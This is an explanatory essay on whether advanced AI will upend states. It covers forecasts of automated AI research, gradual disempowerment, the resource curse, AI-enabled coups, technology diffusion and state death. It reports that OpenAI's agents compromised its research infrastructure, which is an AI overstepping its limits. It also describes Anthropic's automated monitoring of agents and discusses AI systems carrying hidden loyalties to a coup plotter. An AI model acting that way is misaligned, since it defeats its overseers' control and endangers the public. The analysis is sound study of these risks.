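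Mowshowitz considers progress several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and thinks a naive extrapolation leads to full self-improvement within a year. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's Index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations assume that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work already automated. Companies usually automate the easiest tasks first, so the Index could level off well below 100 percent. But Mowshowitz notes that cautious forecasts have also done badly recently, since the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

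### What would settle the dispute

Some observers see the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The workshop led the main writers from both schools to produce a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

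They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans at virtually everything. Before then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. They agree that strong AGI in use within a decade would not be normal. None of them would be much surprised if AI matched experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

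The two sides disagree about what would follow the full automation of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts an explosion of capabilities, and its authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold AI back, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

Neither side had ruled out a doubling of pace under human direction, such as METR found, so it does not settle the dispute. According to the essay, work on measures that could distinguish the two futures was still under way, but the two positions suggest some. These include whether the pace keeps rising after routine work is automated, once growth in computing power is taken into account, and whether models improved inside a company also get better at untidy everyday jobs that nobody trained them on.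 Narayanan and Kapoor will have the better case if benchmark scores rise quickly while AI still fails at filing taxes. If those failures disappear without years of feedback from users, the main bottleneck in their argument will no longer exist.

Observing this would require access to unreleased models. All the authors agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and they support independent audits and more technical expertise in government.

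Even full self-improvement would not speed up everything outside the laboratory. Anthropic points out that a more intelligent AI still could not learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows. These limits support the continuity argument only if the AI does nothing important before those slower processes catch up.

### Pauses inside the companies

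Security concerns have also created friction within AI companies. On 20 July 2026, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training environments. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Some other work resumed under tighter controls. On 7 August, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

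No government had ordered these controls, but they did slow work on Astra. In the week after 7 August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, whose computing power rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 percent, so the restrictions held back OpenAI's most capable model much more than its research as a whole.

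Human checking could become a larger source of delay. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. An automatic monitor screened every action, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. If people had to read every flagged transcript, at ten minutes each, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. The company has avoided that delay by leaving nearly all the checking to AI.

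Short pauses also do little to offset faster research. Amodei's six-week delay applied only to pretraining at Anthropic. But even if a company working at twice its old speed stopped all research for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old speed that year. It would have to stop for six months of every year to cancel out the doubling.

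## States that no longer depend on their citizens' work

Forecasters in 1945 and in the 1990s expected a new technology to destroy the state. Some writers on AI worry instead that states will survive but lose most of their reasons to serve the people who live in them. Nobody has yet observed such a state. The scenario assumes that AI becomes able to do almost all work more cheaply than people can. The frontier companies are trying to build such AI but may not succeed.

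The best-known version is in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper that calls the process gradual disempowerment. People influence a state openly, for example by voting, but also because it cannot run without them. A government needs taxes on their wages, clerks to carry out its decisions, and soldiers and police to enforce them, so even a dictator has to keep many people healthy, trained and reasonably willing. War and taxation created much of this dependence.

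AI could remove each need in turn. As wages fall, a government might tax AI companies' profits instead. It might then replace clerks with software to save money, and later replace soldiers because a rival country has done so. Each step could look sensible, and the whole process, which Mahoney and Thelen would call drift, could leave the constitution and the right to vote unchanged.

Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce one another. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Voters would still elect the politicians, but the politicians would understand less of the laws they passed.

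The result would still be a state by Weber's definition, perhaps with a more secure monopoly of force than any state has today, but its relationship with its population would change.

States have already lost one of these needs, the need for mass armies, without abandoning their citizens. The great powers fought both world wars with mass armies, and several governments extended the vote during or soon after the first. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and most of western Europe did so after the Cold War, yet elections continued and spending on pensions and health care kept rising. But these governments still taxed their citizens' wages and recruited their smaller professional armies from them.

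Pensioners are a better counterexample. Rich countries spend roughly 8 percent of GDP on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work or fight again. Pensioners get this money partly because they vote and partly because younger voters expect to grow old. Votes can protect people who produce nothing, but only while rulers have to respect election results.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses on what governments and companies gain from investing in people. In a hypothetical case, a year of training costs the government $20,000 and raises a worker's lifetime earnings by $80,000. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the government gets back $24,000, so the training pays for itself. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to $20,000, it gets back only $6,000. The government might still pay for the training because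 voters want it, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

Drago and Laine apply this argument to the claim that some jobs are safe because people prefer a human. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but nobody powerful will have an incentive to fund the schools. This underrates the influence of parents, who are numerous and vote. The argument is stronger where voters already have little influence.

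Competition between states could make matters worse, because a government that spends heavily on people it does not need may fall behind one that spends the money on AI. Drago and Laine cite a precedent from McInnes and colleagues' research on the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI-controlled weapons could reverse this change by letting a few people command a large force. But the Roman emperors ruled for centuries with iron-armed infantry, so needing many soldiers does not guarantee that a state will share power with them.

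### Oil states as a precedent

The phrase "intelligence curse" alludes to the resource curse, the claim that wealth from natural resources tends to harm the country that has it. A government funded by oil can tax its people lightly and has less reason to educate them or listen to them.

Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed a literature of hundreds of studies since 2001 and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries. His earlier book, *The Oil Curse* (2012), reported that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

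Such comparisons can mislead because many oil states are in the Middle East, where autocracy also has other causes. The economist Kevin Tsui (2011) therefore studied what happened after countries discovered oil, since discoveries depend a good deal on geology. He estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, more than all but a handful of countries have, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after three decades.

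*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) posed the main challenge. It followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, instead of comparing oil states with other states. It found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic in the long run, and if anything made them less so. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appears in the same data from about 1980. They argued that foreign oil companies had kept most of the profits until the nationalisations of the 1970s, so rulers did not yet have the money the theory is about. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the theory to the few decades since about 1980.

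*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2018) reports that most published studies fit the idea of a curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works. That matters for AI because the scenario relies heavily on one mechanism, the government's need for taxes. In a 2004 study of 113 countries, Ross found that states tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services people got in return, but not when taxes rose relative to people's incomes. If so, a government could use AI revenue to provide generous free services, and its people might be comfortable and ask for little say in government.

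The theory leaves room for very different outcomes in oil states. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by threats to the ruler. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had to win people over, so they had political leverage even though he did not need their taxes.

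Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and spending 3 percent of that a year would give each Norwegian about $9,000. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is good news for the United States and Europe, although Drago and Laine doubt that many countries are as well governed as Norway was.

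In other respects AI might be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and guard its wells. AI would keep improving and could take over those jobs as well.

Another difference is that most oil states own their oil. The political scientist Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that this can help democracy in unequal countries. When the government has oil money, the rich have less reason to oppose majority rule because they need not fear that a majority will tax them heavily. With AI, the rich would own the source of the revenue, so a majority that wanted a share would have to tax them.

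Governments are also far from depending on AI for revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to become more like those of resource states. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate taxes would have to grow to 3.3 times their present size to match oil's share in Norway, and to 23 times to match its share in Saudi Arabia. They would need to grow less if wages fell, because income tax revenue would fall too.

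An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, disputes the claim that people in general would lose economic power. It argues that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and that if AI does earn something, governments can tax it at more than half and hand out the proceeds. The essay predicts that power will become concentrated in a few people, such as business executives and heads of government. These people could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and agree among themselves to prevent it. The essay's guess is that, if developers succeed in making AI do what its overseers intend, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what they intend.

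This is a good objection to the strongest version of gradual disempowerment. It is less comforting for people who live on wages and own no shares, because they would depend on the goodwill of the few either way.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Rulers who want to ignore an election need help from other people, who sometimes refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A commander later testified that he had been told to drag legislators out and had not done so. Less than three hours after the declaration, 190 legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon eventually lost his office. Refusal does not always work. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters, but the government imprisoned him and used other units.

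Seizing power has nearly always required the cooperation of many people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader might need only the systems' cooperation. The paper describes three dangers. A head of government could commission systems that are openly loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give systems a hidden loyalty, which might survive into later models if AI helps build them. Or a few people could have sole use of capabilities that nobody else can match.

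Replacing human commanders with copies of one AI system can make an illegal order more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs ten units to obey, and each human commander independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying. All ten will obey only about 11 percent of the time. Ten copies of one AI system will probably all respond alike, so if the system has an 80 percent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is also roughly 80 percent.

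The same property could make coups harder. A system trained to refuse illegal orders would refuse in all ten units, and nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building in such refusals, having outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single person controls the systems. But the government would have to accept weapons and software that can refuse its orders, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, though not about coups, suggests that governments may object to restrictions that a supplier builds in. Someone also has to decide which orders are illegal, and the two sides in a constitutional crisis often disagree about that.

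Governments are a long way from being able to function without their citizens' work. Most public offices use AI to assist their staff, and human officers still command armies. Soldiers and police do physical work, which is harder to automate than paperwork, so a government might be able to do without clerks years before it could do without soldiers or police.

### Resistance and its timing

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as bystanders. He notes that the feedback loops in these accounts all make the problem worse. Real societies also push back. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers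 whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries with different institutions to develop differently, which makes a single worldwide loss of power less likely.

The reaction could even come before the technology. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that occurs when people expect AI to surpass them and react strongly enough to change how companies develop it or how governments control it. If people expect AI to disempower them, their reaction could therefore prevent it.

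Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support, since voters, politicians and company leaders were already calling for limits while every government still needed its workers. But Congress had not yet acted on those calls, so there was anticipation but little redirection, which falls short of his own definition.

Jedlička's historical examples are also less encouraging than they look. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines still spread. The Swing Riots achieved more. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that nearby unrest helped reformers win seats in the 1831 election, which led to an extension of the vote the next year, though not to farm labourers. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike because the studios could not make new scripted shows without them. Protest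 worked best when the people in power needed the protesters or had reason to fear them, and in this scenario citizens lose that leverage. Jedlička concedes that outcomes are indeterminate and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also process far more information than any individual could and often operate without regard for the people they affect. Following the statistician Cosma Shalizi, he suggests that something like a singularity began with the Industrial Revolution and that this "Slow Singularity" is still going on. In his account, new technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over which social changes should happen and who should benefit. This supports Jedlička, because it treats political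 struggle as a normal part of adoption.

The history of markets and bureaucracies is fairly hopeful, since people who had to live with them also won labour laws, pensions and the vote. But both depend on people to run them, so factory workers can strike and a clerk can quietly ignore a cruel rule. Language models learned from human writing, but an office run on them would not need its clerks to keep working. This history is therefore less reassuring about a fully automated state than about the present one.

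Whether people would act in time depends on which leverage they lose first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem is easier to understand and answer than a sudden coup, and that much of the work on it can wait. This is plausible if office jobs go first, because millions of angry people would have lost their salaries while the government still relied on human police, who have relatives among the unemployed. Drago and Laine do expect robots to lag behind office software.

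The opposite order, in which soldiers and police are replaced before most other workers, would be much more dangerous. The US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty, fewer than one in 250 Americans, so replacing most of them would hardly affect the employment figures. People might not notice any change in their own lives until protest had stopped being a threat. Suppose a government's need for human soldiers and police falls from 100 percent by 10 points a year, mass protest can succeed only while that need is above 50 percent, and people become alarmed after three years. They would then have two years left to act, which is less time than the EU's AI Act took.

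Better surveillance could shorten that period, because opponents might no longer be able to hide their opinions as Eastern Europeans did before 1989. Drago and Laine expect AI to help rulers spot nearly every major threat. Rules about who commands automated forces would therefore be most useful if legislatures passed them before such forces existed. Norway, similarly, had its institutions in place before it had oil.

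## What large samples of technologies and states show

Cases such as the American factory or Meiji Japan can mislead, because people remember striking cases and writers can choose the ones that suit their argument. Large samples make this kind of selection harder. Economists have estimated how long dozens of technologies took to reach more than a hundred countries, and political scientists have recorded which states disappeared after 1816.

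### How long technologies take to arrive

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. In their 2008 draft, the average was 47 years and the median was 35.

Records seldom show when a technology first reached a country, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how use of the technology later grew. Use of a new technology tends to rise quickly at first and then settle into a steady trend. If growth is still slowing sharply, the country probably adopted the technology recently. Comin and Hobijn fit this curve to American data, assume it has the same shape elsewhere, and allow for differences in income.

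For steam and motor ships, which date from an American patent of 1788, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan had steamships in the 1850s, so these dates are a better guide to the whole path of adoption than to the first arrival. The Japanese curve also fits badly, because the Second World War destroyed most of the country's merchant fleet. The method gave usable results for 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. In most of the failed cases, it gave an adoption date more than ten years before the technology was invented.

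Differences between technologies account for 54 percent of the variation in the lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent. This is only modest evidence against the idea that slow national institutions are the main cause of delay. If they were, we might expect the country to matter more, but some technologies may need more institutional change than others in every country.

On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers.

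The Japanese case holds up fairly well in this larger sample. Japan adopted steamships about as late as Latin America did, but its lags for other nineteenth-century inventions were similar to those of other industrial countries, and it adopted a steelmaking process from 1950 five years sooner than those countries did. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore caught up in a similar way a few decades later.

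### Arrival and depth of use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. They also estimated how heavily each country used a technology after it arrived, given the country's income. Their trend lines imply these figures for "Western" countries, a group of 17 that includes Japan, and for the rest:

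| | Technology invented in 1820 | Technology invented in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Lag in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 25% |

Technologies came to reach the two groups at nearly the same time, but the gap in how much they used them widened. Comin and Mestieri calculate that these two trends can explain three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between the groups, which rose from a ratio of 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. In the nineteenth century poorer countries fell behind largely because technologies reached them late, and in the twentieth largely because they used them less. The American firms that have adopted AI but use it for only a few tasks are in a similar position.

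Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization updated the study in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks took only 2 years, but electric cars took 37 and solar power 56. Developing countries matched or exceeded rich ones in coverage by the last three generations of mobile networks in the study. This could mean that the gap in use has begun to close, but coverage counts everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

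These lags also depend on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell of 1954, and electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric taxis were running in London and New York in the 1890s. They treat 4G as a new invention, but mobile companies already had customers and masts when it appeared. For AI, the lag would be about eighty years if measured from the first neural networks, and close to zero in many countries if measured from ChatGPT.

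Both samples also consist of technologies that eventually spread widely. Including failed or abandoned technologies would make diffusion look slower. The samples therefore support the claim that useful technologies now arrive quickly, but not the claim that countries soon make full use of them.

### How often states die

*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) was one of the first systematic studies of why states disappear. Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022), she reports that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. She writes in her book *State Death* that nearly half the states of 1816 no longer exist.

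There were about a third as many states then as now. The United Nations has 193 members, and most counts of the world's states are between 193 and about 200, depending on whether they include places such as Taiwan and Kosovo. If there were about 65 states then, each had roughly a 0.5 percent chance of disappearing in a given year, or 40 percent over a century. At the same rate per state, the world would now lose about one state a year.

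Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. North Vietnam still took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove Iraq out. Fazal also counts some occupations that did not change borders, such as those of Afghanistan and Iraq after the American invasions. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back.

Her main explanation is a norm against conquest. After two world wars fought largely over territory, governments used the UN Charter to ban taking land by force. The United States no longer wanted to conquer territory and saw enforcing the ban as a way to keep the world stable. New states in Africa and the Arab world made similar promises to one another.

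The timing fits, but nuclear weapons appeared in the same year as the Charter, and trade soon made it easier to get another country's resources without invading it. Fazal accepts that both helped. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare, but that states still seized small areas when they thought they could avoid a war. This suggests that fear of a large war restrained states more than respect for a rule did.

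Lists of states also leave out organisations that govern territory without recognition. According to a note by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the political scientist Douglas Lemke has collected data on these "territorial contenders" going back to 1810. After 1945, their death rate seems to have fallen even more than that of recognised states. This is surprising if the main cause of the decline was a rule that protects recognised states, though PRIO interprets the findings as support for the idea that states form a society with shared rules.

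This record gives the continuity argument only limited support. Even before 1945, a state that died usually became part of another state or empire, so its death did not replace the state as the political unit. The data also begin after the Napoleonic wars, so they miss much of the decline in Tilly's count of European political units. And a state can survive without coping well. Fazal cites political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders freed weak rulers from having to build working armies. Mobutu Sese Seko could plunder Zaire for decades partly because no neighbour was likely to annex it.

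The norm may now be weakening. In *Conquests Are Back* (2025), Fazal describes it as a crumbling pillar of the international order. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, tried to take over Ukraine in 2022, and claimed four more Ukrainian regions that September. She worries that other powers will be tempted to do the same if Russia keeps the land and other governments recognise the transfer. In *Might Unmakes Right*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2025) point to President Trump's threats to take territory by force. In January 2025 he refused to rule out using the military to get Greenland or the Panama Canal. Counts of state deaths would be slow to show such a change, because Ukraine can lose a fifth of its territory and still count as a living state.

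### From past technologies to the next one

Anyone using history to estimate the chance that AI will change the main political unit must first choose a reference class, the set of past cases to which AI is supposed to belong. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, provides a convenient one, a list of 24 general-purpose technologies from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology.

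Laplace's rule of succession turns such a list into a probability. If something has happened in s of n cases, and every possible underlying frequency seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that it happens in the next case is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The added numbers prevent a short record from producing certainty. If one technology out of 24 changed the political unit, the chance for the next is 2/26, or about 8 percent. If four did, it is 5/26, or about 19 percent. The rule does not say how many to count, and historians could defend several answers:

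| How history is coded | Count | Chance for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| No technology did it within one lifetime | 0 of 24 | 4% |
| Only the domestication of plants, which made the first states possible | 1 of 24 | 8% |
| Plants, writing, bronze and railways | 4 of 24 | 19% |
| Plants and gunpowder, with gunpowder and nuclear weapons added to the list | 2 of 26 | 11% |
| Only plants, leaving out the five newest technologies because their effects are unfinished | 1 of 19 | 10% |

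Farming took thousands of years to produce states, so it does not meet the definition of revolutionary change used here, and a strict reader would choose the first row. A more generous reader would say that writing let officials run the first city-states, that bronze weapons put small elites in charge, and that railways helped governments unify Germany and Italy. The list leaves out gunpowder, perhaps the best candidate of the past thousand years, because Lipsey and his co-authors were interested in technologies with many economic uses.

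How the technologies are coded affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does. Some statisticians would add half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which changes the 8 percent to 6 and the 19 percent to 18. Even if one in 24 is the right count, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent. The rule also treats the 24 technologies as independent trials, although steam engines, factories and railways spread together.

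Survivors also often decide how historical cases are classified. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that history has no example of a true singularity and that institutions eventually absorbed every past disruption. One of its examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. European states absorbed that disruption, but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it. By 1533 Spanish forces had taken both capitals, and smallpox had killed much of the empires' population. This survivorship bias may also distort the record on nuclear war.

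### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a very different reference class in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three eras of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, and every 909 years once they farmed. In the industrial era, the underlying doubling time is 6.3 years, but the world economy as a whole still grows more slowly because it includes the older farming mode.

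Growth became about 246 times faster with farming and 144 times faster with industry. If a new era brought a similar jump, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the data "weakly" suggested such a change within the next century. On this view, electricity and the computer fit the pattern because they belonged to the industrial era, and AI could be another such technology or the start of a new era.

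If AI starts a new era, the only precedents are farming, which made states possible, and industry, which helped territorial states replace most of the world's other political units. If both count, Laplace's rule gives 75 percent. If only farming counts, because western Europe had territorial states before it had factories, the rule gives 50 percent. If AI has a 20 percent chance of starting a new era, using 50 percent in that case and the 8 percent from the list of 24 technologies otherwise gives a combined estimate of about 16 percent. This is twice the estimate from the list alone, and most of the difference comes from the assumed 20 percent, which can't be estimated from either reference class.

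Hanson's argument depends most on his estimates of early growth, which are his least reliable data. Economists infer Stone Age output from population, assuming that most people lived near subsistence, and the population figures are themselves rough guesses. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that such figures are too unreliable to show the shape of early growth. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer had fitted similar data with a single process, without separate eras, in which a larger population produces more ideas and so grows faster. With so few reliable data points, several curves fit about equally well.

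A break that looks sharp over two million years can be slow for the people living through it. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and British output per person grew by well under 1 percent a year for much of the Industrial Revolution. In the United States, income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, computers and the internet. This steadiness is good evidence that most new technologies do not change the growth rate. Hanson's theory also implies this, so the steadiness does not settle whether AI will change it.

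### Tests for a break

Past cases leave the answer open, so some writers have proposed signs to watch for. Makrehchi lists five tests but gives no numerical thresholds for them.

The first test is whether simple trends still predict how well AI systems perform. It is easy to run if forecasters publish their predictions beforehand and others check them against new models' scores. But it measures how predictable progress is more than how fast it is, so AI progress would count as continuous even if it accelerated rapidly, as long as forecasters had expected it to.

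A better test is whether AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can measure part of this if they have access to unreleased models, but someone still has to decide what counts as "material". If the word is read strictly, Anthropic's own index suggests that this had not happened by August 2026.

Makrehchi also asks whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress. Power use and chip sales are fairly easy to measure, but almost every activity has some limit, so AI could always pass this test. A more useful measure would be the pace of progress after allowing for computing power. That pace also matters in the dispute over AI research.

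His test of governance is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, or harm grows faster than oversight. This is the hardest to measure. California's new duty to report critical incidents could raise the number of known incidents even if AI became safer, and nobody has a good count of the accidents that audits prevented. Researchers could at least compare the number of serious incidents per million hours of use, if the reporting rules stayed the same.

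Finally, he asks whether labour markets, schools and law adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months. Researchers can measure some of this, such as how long unemployed people take to find work, or how long a law takes to go from proposal to enforcement. But a law may pass without solving the problem, and researchers would have to define "overwhelmed" before the event, or both sides could claim that the result supported them.

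In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more precise economic test, based on whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. If it does, he would call the change gradual, even though doubling in four years means growing 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. Statisticians could check this with existing data, with some delay and the errors that the productivity J-curve describes, but the result would come too late to serve as a warning.

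None of these tests directly measures whether the state remains the political unit. Observers could check this by seeing whether a government can still force a leading AI company to withdraw a model, as the United States did in June 2026, and whether officials or the company decide when the model returns.
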